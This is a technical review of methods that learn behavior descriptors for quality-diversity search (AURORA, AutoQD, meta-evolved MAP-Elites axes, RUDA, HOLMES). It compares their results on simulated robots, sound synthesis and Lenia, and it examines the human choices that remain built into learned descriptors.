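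### Evolving the axes of a map

Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020), in *Learning behaviour-performance maps with meta-evolution*, applied a related idea to MAP-Elites and walking robots. They argue that a designer, who has to choose a map's axes before knowing what will happen to the robot, cannot know which axes will make the map most useful for adapting. They therefore let one evolutionary algorithm search for the axes while many copies of MAP-Elites use the ones it proposes.

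People still supply a long list of features. Each axis of the map is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights evolve. Suppose the list contains only the contact share of one leg and a measure of body tilt, both between 0 and 1, and the map has a single axis with ten intervals. Gait A has a contact share of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.25, and gait B has a contact share of 0.25 and a tilt of 1.

| Weights (contact, tilt) | Gait A | Gait B | Result |
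|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Same interval, so only the better gait stays |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.925 | Different intervals, so both stay |

The algorithm chooses between such sets of weights in five steps.

1. Run many random controllers and store each one in a database with its full list of features and its performance.
2. Draw several sets of weights at random.
3. For each set, build a map, fill it from the database, and let MAP-Elites continue from there.
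4. Score each finished map on what it is for, such as how well its gaits work in changed conditions.
5. Shift the random draw toward the sets of weights that scored well, and return to step 3 with new ones.

An established algorithm called CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell curve in many dimensions, then moves and reshapes the curve after every round. The database saves computation because moving a stored gait into a new map requires only a new weighted sum, not a new simulation.

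Bossens and colleagues compared their system with MAP-Elites on user-defined behavior spaces and report that their system learned high-performing gaits both with and without damage to the robot. It is less clear how much room for improvement there was, since even randomly drawn features had done almost as well as foot contact in the 2015 tests.

Two follow-ups extended the method. *On the use of feature-maps and parameter control for improved quality-diversity meta-evolution* (2021) allows axes that are not simple weighted sums, adjusts settings such as the mutation rate during the run, and changes the database so that it no longer loses good or unusual solutions. *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution* (2021) justifies the approach by two limitations of MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites cannot handle many axes, and it never tests the solutions in its map under changed conditions, so it doesn't necessarily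 favor those that still perform well when conditions change.

### One full cycle of AURORA

Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, objects that learning from successes requires someone to define success, which usually takes knowledge of the robot or the task. That is awkward when the robot is supposed to find out what it can do. His algorithm, AURORA, learns from recordings of any behavior, successful or not. It trains an encoder on the recordings in the archive and uses that encoder to produce the descriptors that organize the archive.

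The encoder is usually one half of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, called a code, and the second network produces an approximation of the recording from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the approximation, so the code has to keep the information needed to rebuild the recording. A simpler alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of the readings that vary most across recordings.

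Grillotti and Cully (2021) describe a cycle in detail in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm with four joints pushes a puck around a walled table. Eight joint angles control the arm, four for its starting pose and four for its final pose. Each recording contains the puck's position every tenth of a second for five seconds, which makes 50 positions, or 100 numbers.

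1. Run a batch of 128 random controllers and record the puck's path for each.
2. Feed each recording to the encoder, which returns ten numbers. These are the controller's descriptor.
3. Store a controller if the distance from its descriptor to the nearest stored one exceeds a threshold, $d_{\min}$. Otherwise it can get in only by replacing a similar controller that is already there.
4. Pick stored controllers, copy them with random changes, run the copies, encode their recordings and try to store them.
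5. After ten rounds, retrain the encoder on the recordings of everything in the archive.
6. Compute new descriptors for all stored controllers, then take them out of the archive and try to store them again.
7. Continue from step 4, and retrain after rounds 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on.

The archive uses a distance threshold instead of the grid cells of MAP-Elites. Retraining becomes less frequent during a run because nearly every recording is new at the start, while a late archive changes little from one round to the next.

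Step 6 is necessary because retraining changes what the numbers in the code stand for. Suppose the code is a single number, and the archive holds three controllers that leave the puck at (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2). The early recordings differed mostly from left to right, so the encoder learned to output the first coordinate. The codes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are all further apart than the threshold of 0.3, so all three controllers can stay in the archive. After retraining, the encoder outputs the second coordinate, and the codes become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The last two controllers are now only 0.1 apart, so one of them must be removed.

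Keeping the old codes would also cause errors with new controllers. The retrained encoder would give the code 0.1 to a controller that leaves the puck at (0.1, 0.1). The first controller's old code is also 0.1, so the new controller would look like a copy of it, even though the two leave the puck at opposite ends of the table.

Cully found that the archive often shrinks after retraining and then quickly grows back as the search finds new kinds of behavior.

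### Keeping the archive at a workable size

Learning the behavior space also means the threshold $d_{\min}$ has to be adjusted. In a hand-made space, a user can decide that two robots count as different if they stop more than 5 centimeters apart. The scale of a learned space can change with every retraining and from one run to the next, so a fixed threshold could admit almost every solution at one time and almost none at another. AURORA's users instead set the number of solutions they want, and the program adjusts the threshold to match.

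The 2019 version estimated the right threshold from the size of the cloud of descriptors:

$$d_{\min}=\frac{D}{(K N)^{1/n}}$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two descriptors, $N$ is the target number of solutions, $n$ is the number of numbers in the code, and $K$ is a constant. The formula assumes that the descriptors spread evenly through a ball, and the error from this assumption grows quickly with $n$. With the settings from the air-hockey task ($K = 18$ and $N = 10{,}000$) and a largest distance of 10, the threshold is 0.024 for a two-number code but 3.0 for a ten-number code. With ten numbers, a new solution would have to be almost a third of that largest distance away from every stored solution. In the experiments by Grillotti and Cully, the air-hockey archive was nearly empty once the code had more than four numbers.

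Their replacement doesn't estimate anything. It checks the archive's current size $|C|$ in every round and corrects the threshold:

$$d_{\min}\leftarrow d_{\min}\left(1+K'\left(|C|-N\right)\right)$$

With their constant of $K' = 0.000005$ and a target of 10,000, an archive of 12,000 solutions raises the threshold by 1 percent per round, and an archive of 8,000 lowers it by 1 percent. The new threshold affects solutions already in the archive only when the program takes them all out and stores them again, which it does every ten rounds. If it waited 500 rounds and the archive stayed at 12,000, the threshold would grow about 145-fold, and the next refill would throw out nearly everything. In the tests, waiting 500 rounds did lower coverage. With a wait of ten rounds, the archive stayed near its target size for every code length they tried.

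### How AURORA compared with hand-made descriptors

Cully first used a simulated task in which a launcher throws a projectile that bounces along the ground. The height and distance of the projectile's highest point describe its whole path, so a hand-made descriptor with those two numbers is about as good as possible. He measured how far the spread of throws found with other descriptors diverged from the spread found with this one, where 0 means no difference. The table gives medians over 20 runs of a million throws each.

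| Descriptor | Divergence from the hand-made result |
|---|---|
| AURORA with PCA (two versions) | 0.051 and 0.053 |
| AURORA with an autoencoder, retrained during the search | 0.097 |
| The same autoencoder, trained beforehand and then left alone | 0.528 |
| The launcher's own two settings | 0.686 |
| The full 100-number path, with Voronoi cells placed using sample throws | 0.704 |
| The full 100-number path, with Voronoi cells placed without samples | 3.2 |

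The last row shows why compression helps. Most lists of 100 random numbers describe a projectile that jumps from place to place, so almost none of the cells corresponds to a physically possible throw. The launcher's settings worked badly as descriptors because some ranges of force and angle give nearly the same throw, and the archive stored many versions of it. Cully used no performance measure in these tests, so the results are not evidence about quality.

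The air hockey experiment uses a different score because nobody knows the full set of possible paths. The table is divided into 100 squares, and for each square the score measures what share of the 100 squares the puck crossed on at least one stored path ending there. AURORA with an autoencoder scored about the same as the hand-made descriptor, the puck's final position, and AURORA with PCA scored slightly higher.

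Grillotti and Cully added performance measures and two harder kinds of recording, and ran each version 20 times. They placed every archive on a 40-by-40 grid over the hand-made descriptor, which put AURORA at a disadvantage because the competing search had used that descriptor throughout.

| Task | Recording | Hand-made descriptor | Coverage | Average performance on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
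| Wheeled robot in a maze | Picture of the whole maze, 12,288 numbers | Robot's final position | Close to hand-made | Close to hand-made |
| Six-legged robot | Picture from above, 12,288 numbers | Robot's final position | Close to hand-made | Close to hand-made |
| Air hockey | Puck's path, 100 numbers | Puck's final position | Close to hand-made | Worse than hand-made |

AURORA's archives also varied in ways that the hand-made descriptor didn't measure. With codes of more than two numbers, the six-legged robots ended up tilted at a wider range of angles than with the hand-made descriptor, and in some runs they learned to roll onto their backs. Pucks took more varied routes to the same place. The variety of routes probably explains the lower performance in air hockey, because an archive that keeps many routes to each spot has less room to improve each one.

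Grillotti and Cully point out that the recordings in all three tasks contained enough information to compute the hand-made descriptor. In the maze, a picture of the robot carries the same information as its position. The encoder therefore had to recover a feature that was plainly visible in its data, which is easier than finding a faint one.

Even then, the two-number code for the maze was tangled, so robots that stopped close together could have codes far apart. The tangle mostly disappeared when the researchers trained a fresh encoder on the finished archive. They suspect it came from training bit by bit on an unevenly explored maze. The learned axes thus depended partly on the order of the robot's discoveries.

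DeLeNoX (2013) and TAXONS (2020) are closely related to AURORA. DeLeNoX alternated between searching and training an autoencoder, but it reset the autoencoder before every training phase. TAXONS keeps its autoencoder and refines it, as AURORA does. Both build on novelty search, so neither improves solutions after storing them, and their archives grow by a fixed number of solutions per round. In the comparison by Grillotti and Cully, AURORA's coverage rose faster than that of TAXONS in all three tasks. Plain novelty search with the hand-made descriptor still covered far more of the six-legged robot's grid than any other method, including AURORA.

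These were simulations from 2019 and 2021, but in 2025 Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues trained a four-legged robot that used learned descriptors on real hardware.

### AutoQD and the states a policy visits

An autoencoder learns to rebuild recordings, and the numbers that do this best aren't necessarily the best for telling behaviors apart. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) starts from a mathematical description of behavior instead. It works with policies, rules that choose an action in each state. For a robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, and the action the forces its motors apply.

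The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ says how much of its time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with early steps counting more than late ones:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(S_t=s,A_t=a\mid\pi)$$

$P$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Suppose a policy spends its first step in state X and every later step in state Y, always taking the same action. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, X gets a weight of $0.5$ and Y gets $0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.5$. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the value used in the experiments, X gets 0.001 and Y gets 0.999.

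Under standard assumptions, including that the policy observes the full state, each policy has a unique occupancy measure. At this stage, describing a policy by its occupancy measure therefore loses no information, unlike describing it by foot contact.

An occupancy measure is a distribution over too many states and actions to store or compare directly, so AutoQD summarizes it using 100 random cosine waves. It measures the height of each wave at every state and action the policy visits, then averages the heights. The 100 averages make up the policy's embedding. If two policies visit the same states and actions equally often, their embeddings are identical; otherwise, at least some of the averages will probably differ.

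Two waves are enough to see the principle. Three policies move along a line, and only their position $x$ matters.

| Policy | Average position | Average of $\cos x$ | Average of $\cos 2x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spends half its time at 0 and half at $\pi$ | $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Stays at $\pi/2$ | $\pi/2$ | 0 | −1 |

The second wave separates the last two policies, which would be indistinguishable using the first wave alone or a descriptor that recorded the average position.

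Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, an established measure of how much the two distributions differ. The probability of a large error falls exponentially as the numbers of recorded runs and waves increase.

A grid with 100 axes is impossible to fill, so AutoQD reduces the embedding to four numbers with a version of PCA that gives better-performing policies more weight. It rescales each of the four so that 90 percent of the stored policies fall between −1 and 1, then divides each axis into ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. A search algorithm related to MAP-Elites fills the grid, and AutoQD recalculates the axes after rounds 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of 500.

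The proof applies to the embedding but not to the four numbers it is reduced to. If the embeddings of two policies differ only in a direction that the reduction drops, the policies get the same descriptor, however far apart their occupancy measures are.

### What AutoQD found on six simulated robots

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with several other methods on six standard control tasks. One baseline used the same search algorithm with hand-made descriptors, foot-contact frequencies for every robot except the swimmer. Another used a version of AURORA that encodes only the last state of a run, rather than the full paths and pictures described above.

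They scored every collection on the hand-made grid (the QD-score columns below, in units of 10,000). They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different policies a collection contains, so a thousand near-copies score close to 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Simulated robot | QD-score: AutoQD | QD-score: hand-made | QD-score: AURORA | Vendi: AutoQD | Vendi: hand-made | Vendi: AURORA |
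|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score in all six tasks, even though the hand-made descriptors defined the grid used to compute that score. As in the hardest maze in *Quality Diversity*, searching along other axes gave a better collection than searching along the axes used for scoring.

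The Vendi columns are weaker evidence because the researchers calculated similarity for that score from the same kind of wave averages that AutoQD uses for its axes. They drew a separate, larger set of waves for the scoring, but the score still measures differences between policies in much the same way as AutoQD.

The hand-made descriptors may have done poorly partly because of the search algorithm. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also tested them with a stronger algorithm, which uses gradients to improve policies, and it outperformed the hand-made baseline in the table. They have not yet combined AutoQD with an algorithm of that kind, because AutoQD's changing axes can make the algorithm's training unstable. The comparison also has only three runs per method.

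The two tasks where AutoQD did less well show what can go wrong with learned axes. On HalfCheetah it found many varied but slow policies that slid along the ground with tiny leg movements. On Walker2d it concentrated on the joints nearest the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Sliding and small foot movements are stable and easy to find, so they probably filled the archive early and then shaped the axes, and the four-number descriptor could represent little else.

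For the downstream test on BipedalWalker, the researchers changed the ground's friction or the robot's mass and measured how well the best policy in each collection performed. On this task, both learned descriptors did far better than the hand-made baseline, which used foot contact. Summed over all friction levels, AutoQD's best policy scored 1,430, AURORA's 1,309 and the baseline's 30. When the mass changed, the scores were 296, 261 and 13. AutoQD's collection also contained many policies that failed under the new conditions, so a user would have to test the policies to find the good ones.

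### Hand-made and learned axes for sounds

Most of this literature is about robots, so a study of synthetic sound is a useful check. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites to evolve small networks that generate four-second sounds. The program described each sound's tone color, and how it changes over time, with 96 numbers. PCA or an autoencoder reduced these to two, which served as the axes of a 100-by-100 grid. In the "retrained" versions, after generations 50, 150, 300 and so on, the program refitted the axes to the sounds found so far.

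The hand-chosen axes were spectral slope, which describes how quickly a sound's energy falls off toward high frequencies, and spectral rolloff, the frequency below which most of the energy lies. The team calculated about ten common acoustic features for some 290,000 recorded sounds and picked these two because they varied a lot and overlapped little. A musician might have chosen different features than this careful statistical rule did.

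Performance was a sound's similarity to one reference sound. Diversity was the average distance between the feature vectors of all pairs of stored sounds. Each version had five runs of 300,000 evaluations.

| Axes | Coverage of its own grid | Average performance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.886 | 0.662 | 0.148 |
| PCA, fixed | 0.752 | 0.570 | 0.512 |
| PCA, retrained | 0.444 | 0.425 | 0.514 |
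| Autoencoder, fixed | 0.636 | 0.543 | 0.297 |
| Autoencoder, retrained | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.343 |

The hand-made axes led to the fullest grid and the best scores but also to the least varied sounds, many of them noisy. Someone who judged the searches by coverage or performance would have picked the version with about a quarter of the diversity.

The diversity figures are somewhat biased toward PCA, which finds the directions in which the 96 numbers vary most. The diversity score measures spread in the same kind of numbers, while the hand-made axes came from different calculations. When Jónsson and colleagues placed the sounds from the learned spaces on the hand-made grid, those sounds reached most of its areas, although searching directly on that grid covered it best. The learned axes therefore lost some variety in slope and rolloff but gained a great deal in other respects.

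The team credits retraining with keeping the search from stagnating, but in the table it added almost nothing to the PCA version's diversity and lowered coverage and performance. It also had little effect on the autoencoder's diversity.

The performance measure mattered nearly as much as the axes. Replacing hand-made axes with PCA raised diversity from 0.15 to 0.51. Comparing each sound with the 15 most similar sounds in a large collection, instead of with one fixed sound, then raised the retrained PCA version's diversity to 0.80.

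### What these methods remove

With these methods, people no longer write the formula for each axis, such as one that computes the share of time each leg touches the ground. AURORA's users supply pictures or paths instead, and AutoQD uses the states and actions that the simulator already outputs. Meta-evolution leaves more to people, who still list the features that the program combines.

Learning a descriptor helps most when nobody knows how to write a formula for one. There is no standard way to calculate how two pictures of a robot differ, and AURORA's robots ended up tilted and on their backs though nobody had listed tilt as a feature. People still make many other choices, such as what to record and how many numbers the code may have.

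Without a formula, the axes also have no names. The user of a foot-contact map can ask for the fastest gait that keeps the left front leg off the ground, because the map has cells for that. In a learned space, the user doesn't know which cells hold such gaits and has to measure the stored gaits one by one. Grillotti and Cully add that a standard autoencoder is likely to arrange its codes differently in two runs of the same experiment, so users can't compare two learned archives cell by cell either. Partly for this reason, the studies of AURORA, AutoQD and sound all used hand-made axes to judge what the searches had found with learned ones.

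## Checking a learned descriptor for choices that people still made

A learned descriptor has no formula to read, so finding the choices people made requires following the data from the sensors to the archive. Seven settings along that path can affect the result: what the program records, for how long, in which units, which encoder and training loss people use to compress the recording, how many numbers the encoder can output, how the archive measures distance, and which search supplied the training data.

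Two extensions of AURORA, the algorithm that keeps retraining an encoder on its own archive, illustrate the choices people still make. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) presents RUDA, which favors solutions close to those that have already proved useful for a given task. *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Cazenille, 2021) presents multi-container AURORA, which fills several archives at once, each with its own encoder. The table compares them with AURORA's air-hockey test.

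| Check | AURORA, air hockey | RUDA, six-legged robot | Multi-container AURORA, two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Position of the puck | 12 joint angles, position and orientation of the body | 24 readings, including joint angles, joint speeds and laser distances |
| Duration | 5 seconds, ten samples a second | 3 seconds, ten samples a second | 300 steps, averaged in blocks of 30 |
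| Units | One kind of quantity | Angles beside positions | Angles, speeds and distances together |
| Encoder's training goal | Rebuild the recording | Rebuild the recording | Rebuild the recording, in some versions also differ from the other encoders |
| Numbers in the code | 10 | 10 | 2 per archive |
| Distance | Straight line | Straight line, stretched near useful solutions | Grid cells, in most versions after spreading the codes evenly |
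| Training data | The archive so far | The archive so far | 10,000 random controllers, then everything that entered any archive |

### What the recording leaves out

An encoder cannot separate two behaviors whose recordings are identical. In the air-hockey test, the program recorded the puck but not the arm, so two different swings count as one behavior if they send the puck along the same path. Someone who studies arm movements would have recorded the arm.

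Lenia is a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life in which simple local rules turn a starting picture into stripes, spirals or compact moving "creatures". In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) searched Lenia for patterns, recording only the picture after 200 steps. As they acknowledge, this directs the search toward appearance and leaves out movement. A creature that crosses the picture and one that stands still can end up looking the same. The search still found interesting movement, but only as a side effect.

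Sampling and averaging also remove differences between behaviors. RUDA's controller sends 50 commands a second, but the program records only ten samples in that time. A joint that swung exactly ten times a second would have the same angle in every sample and look motionless. Cazenille averages leg angles over blocks of 30 steps, so a leg that swings evenly around its middle position within each block has about the same average as a leg that stays still in that position. He also cut each trial from 3,000 steps to 300, so a gait that fails at step 400 can look the same in the recording as one that lasts.

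One test is to rerun the stored controllers, without a new search, and record something the encoder never received. If this matters for the task and varies a lot among solutions with nearly equal codes, the encoder's original recording is too narrow. Another test, which takes more computation, is to repeat the whole search with one signal removed, or with trials twice as long, and place both archives on the same hand-made grid. This could check the prediction that leaving out the rear-leg joints would hurt the recovery of the four-legged robot of 2025.

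### How the unit can pick the descriptor

Suppose a recording of a robot arm contains two readings that vary independently. The gripper's position along a rail has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, and the angle of one joint has a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The user wants a one-number descriptor and uses PCA to find it. PCA keeps the direction of greatest variance, and variance is the square of the standard deviation.

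| Position in | Angle in | Variance of position | Variance of angle | What PCA keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters | Degrees | 0.25 | 400 | The angle |
| Meters | Radians | 0.25 | 0.12 | The position |
| Centimeters | Degrees | 2,500 | 400 | The position |

The arm did exactly the same things in all three rows. Twenty degrees is about 0.35 radians, and that conversion alone changes the descriptor.

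The change affects which solutions the archive keeps. Suppose one arm has its gripper at 0.2 meters and its joint at 30 degrees, and another has its gripper at 1.0 meter and its joint at 31 degrees. If the descriptor is the joint angle, the two are near-duplicates, and the archive will probably keep only the better one. It would keep both if the descriptor were the gripper position. Logging angles in degrees could therefore remove a solution that a user needs for reaching bins in different places.

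That makes the unit a human specification, though the person who chose it probably had no purpose in mind, unlike someone who picks foot contact as an axis.

The usual remedy is to divide each reading by its standard deviation, so that both have a variance of 1. Even a slight correlation between them then determines which direction PCA picks. If position and angle have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.1 along their sum and 0.9 along their difference, so the descriptor becomes an equal mixture of the two. Rescaling also gives a movement more weight when more sensors record it. If the robot logs three joint angles that always move together, their common direction has a variance of 3, and the position, still at 1, drops out again. And a reading that contains only sensor noise counts as much as one that records a real movement.

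Autoencoders have the same weakness, because their training loss usually adds up squared errors over all readings. RUDA's loss is the mean squared error over 18 signals, and Grillotti and Cully mention no rescaling. If they log positions in meters and angles in radians, as their other formulas suggest, the numbers are roughly similar in size and the effect may be mild. Logging the body's position in centimeters instead would multiply the weight of its errors by 10,000. AutoQD's random waves raise the same concern, since a wave rises and falls faster along a reading with larger values, unless the program rescales the readings first.

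This setting takes the least compute to test of the seven. The test is to convert the units, refit the encoder to existing recordings, and check whether solutions still have the same neighbors. The search is worth running again only if they don't.

### What the encoder assumes

Researchers call a code disentangled if it gives each factor that produced the recordings, such as speed and tilt, its own number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone cannot guarantee such a code, however good the encoder is.

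Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ with a joint density

$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

For any such density there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(\mathbf{z})$ has exactly the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, although each of its numbers depends on all of the original factors:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

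The two descriptions therefore account equally well for every recording. A method that has only the recordings can't tell which is the "true" one, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

An example with two factors makes this concrete. Let $a$ be a robot's tilt and $b$ its speed, both rescaled so that they are independent and follow the same bell curve around 0. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

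These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. One robot has tilt 1 and speed 1, and another has tilt 1 and speed −1. They have the same tilt in the original description, but in the new one they are at (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so neither number matches.

This change rotates the space and preserves all distances. It would alter the cells of a grid but not an archive like AURORA's, which uses only distances. Other changes alter distances too. One example is a twist that turns each point around the center by an angle that grows with its distance from the center. The overall distribution stays the same because each point moves along a circle on which all positions were equally likely. Two behaviors that lie 1 and 2 units from the center in the same direction are 1 unit apart. If the twist leaves the inner one in place and moves the outer one halfway around, they end up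 3 units apart.

Locatello and colleagues say that the theorem rules out success only for arbitrary data without built-in assumptions, and that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. They suggest using the order of events in time, or learners that can interact with what they observe, and a robot has both. AURORA also doesn't need one number per factor, only distances that make sense for the job. But the theorem does imply that the data alone can't have picked an "unsupervised" descriptor. People chose the network and the loss, which supplied assumptions that favored one description over others that fit the data equally well.

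The random seed also affects what an encoder learns. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 small encoders, using six methods, six settings of each method's main strength parameter, 50 seeds and seven sets of pictures. They then scored how well each encoder separated the factors that had generated the pictures. On average, the method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. The setting that did best on one score and one set of pictures did at least as well as a random pick on a new score and new pictures only 54.9 percent of the time. A longer treatment, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the scores sometimes give conflicting measures of separation.

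The percentages come from 2018 encoders and mostly artificial pictures, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size in newer models. The theorem still holds. A given descriptor can be tested by training the encoder on the same recordings with several seeds and at least one other loss, and listing each solution's ten nearest neighbors every time. If the lists mostly agree, the seed has little effect on which solutions compete.

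### How many numbers, and how many encoders

The length of the code limits how many kinds of difference it can capture. In AURORA's test with the six-legged robot, the archive covered a wide range of final positions at every code length Grillotti and Cully tried, but it covered fewer body orientations with a two-number code than with longer ones. Moving the robot across the picture presumably changes more pixels than tilting it, so a short code captures position first. A good test is therefore to vary the code length and measure coverage of a feature outside the hand-made descriptor, because position coverage alone would have missed this difference.

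Cazenille argues that a complex task needs several codes at once, because any single encoder biases the search toward a few niches. He tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, with 2,500 cells in total, 100,000 evaluations after the random start, and 20 runs per version. The table counts a solution once even if it appears in several archives.

| Descriptors | QD-score (standard deviation) | Coverage, percent | Best single performance |
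|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-made pair | 321 (17) | 44 | 34.3 |
| Four hand-made pairs | 439 (7) | 58 | 33.2 |
| One learned pair | 603 (94) | 95 | 14.1 |
| Four learned pairs | 505 (47) | 77 | 17.1 |
| Nine learned pairs | 604 (31) | 78 | 24.0 |
| 25 learned pairs | 446 (9) | 64 | 20.7 |

In Cazenille's experiments, nine learned archives scored no better on average than one, but their runs differed far less from each other and their best walker was better. With a single encoder, the result depended heavily on which code it happened to learn. These results support a narrower claim than his conclusion that several archives find more diverse solutions than one.

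The comparison with hand-made axes is weaker than it looks because each version is scored on its own axes. A code that spreads its solutions evenly over the grid will fill more of it, whatever the solutions are like. The hand-made versions also found much better walkers, although their axes were not very well chosen. The grid of hip and knee angles for one leg looked nearly like a mirror image of the grid for the other.

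Etcheverry and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by measuring every search in every behavior space. They built five spaces with eight dimensions each. Three used formulas to describe the frequencies in a texture, the shape of an outline and the statistics of the picture, respectively. The other two used encoders trained beforehand on a large database of Lenia patterns. One encoder used whole pictures, and the other used cropped patches because whole-picture encoders handled fine detail badly. The search had no performance measure. It chose a target point in one of the spaces, took the stored settings that had come closest to it, and varied them. Each search produced 5,000 patterns, the first 1,000 at random, and was repeated ten times.

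Each search found great variety in its own space and little in the others. The one that used texture frequencies returned vertical stripes at every possible spacing. The formula rewarded this, though the people who wrote it had meant to capture textures in general. Searches in the two learned spaces had the same problem, so learning the axes didn't by itself produce broader variety.

### Which distances count

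AURORA measures distance in a straight line between codes, and both extensions changed that. An autoencoder's codes tend to crowd around the middle, so many cells of a grid stay empty while solutions in the center compete fiercely. Cazenille stretched the codes until they filled each axis evenly. With four learned archives, coverage rose from 39 to 61 percent, while the best performance hardly moved (24.6 before, 23.3 after). The stretch changed neither the encoder's design nor the recordings' format, only how far apart solutions counted, much as squaring a robot's height would. (His table gives the unstretched version the same coverage with and without duplicates, although it had many, so one of those entries is probably a mistake.)

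RUDA uses distance to bring a purpose back in. Every ten rounds, a program that people wrote for the job at hand picks the solutions it finds useful, and RUDA stores them in a list of up to 200. Each new candidate gets a relevance, which is 1 divided by its average distance to the 15 nearest solutions on the list. RUDA then multiplies the candidate's distances to everything in the archive by this number:

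$$d(x, y) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert \tilde{b}_i - b_x \rVert\right)^{-1} \lVert b_x - b_y \rVert$$

Here $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the codes of the candidate and of a stored solution, $\tilde{b}_i$ are the codes of the useful solutions nearest to the candidate, and $k$ is 15.

Suppose two candidates each lie 0.2 from the closest stored solution, and the archive admits anything farther away than 0.3. The first is on average 0.5 from its useful neighbors, so its relevance is 2, its distance counts as 0.4, and it gets in. The second is on average 4 away, so its relevance is 0.25 and its distance counts as 0.05. It can enter only by replacing a similar solution. The archive therefore collects many slightly different solutions near useful behavior and few elsewhere.

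Grillotti and Cully tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with a neural-network controller, with ten runs per method. The robot had three tasks: reaching random targets, walking forward fast, and rolling halfway onto its back. They gave RUDA no performance measure, but gave one to the competing methods without the stretched distance.

- **Walking forward.** RUDA, and a simpler variant that stretched distances between plain averages of the 18 signals, beat every method without the stretch, including a search on hand-made foot contact.
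- **Reaching targets.** RUDA needed significantly fewer moves than AURORA, but hand-made final position was still best.
- **Rolling over.** RUDA's archive as a whole came closer to the required angle than AURORA's.

RUDA dropped the handwritten axes and the performance measure, but it needs a program that identifies useful solutions. For walking forward, that program returned the ten solutions that had traveled farthest, so it still acted as a performance measure. Specialization also reduced variety on the hand-made grids for foot contact and body orientation, where RUDA covered less than the methods without the stretch. Among gaits that traveled more than 1.4 meters in three seconds, however, RUDA had more variety than those methods.

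A researcher can check the effect of the distance by filling the archive twice from the same pool of solutions, with the same encoder but a different distance each time. Any difference between the two archives is then due to the distance alone.

### Which search supplied the data

An encoder learns from whatever the search has found, so the early stages of a run can fix what counts as different later on. In the Lenia experiments, a single encoder was trained again every 100 patterns, but its features essentially stopped changing after the first 200 of the 5,000. The search then found many kinds of compact creatures but few kinds of stripes and spirals.

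HOLMES, Etcheverry and colleagues' method, starts with one small encoder and adds more. When an encoder's reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES freezes it, splits its patterns into two clusters, and trains a new encoder on each. After 11 splits there were 23 encoders, which together were smaller than the single large one. The encoders' features differed strongly from one another, and the search found more variety than random exploration did among both creatures and stripes.

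The tree also lets a user steer the search. After each split, the search paused while a program standing in for the user scored the current groups, about six scores each time, or some 66 in total. The program counted how many patterns in each group an existing classifier labeled as creatures or as non-creatures. The search then spent more of its effort in the groups with high scores, and variety of the preferred kind rose further. Separately, a human evaluator judged which of the five spaces best matched a person's sense of variety for each kind of pattern. The winning spaces agreed with the evaluator 98 and 92 percent of the time, and the researchers used them for the final scoring. People therefore supplied both the two categories and the measure of variety, even in a test of very light guidance.

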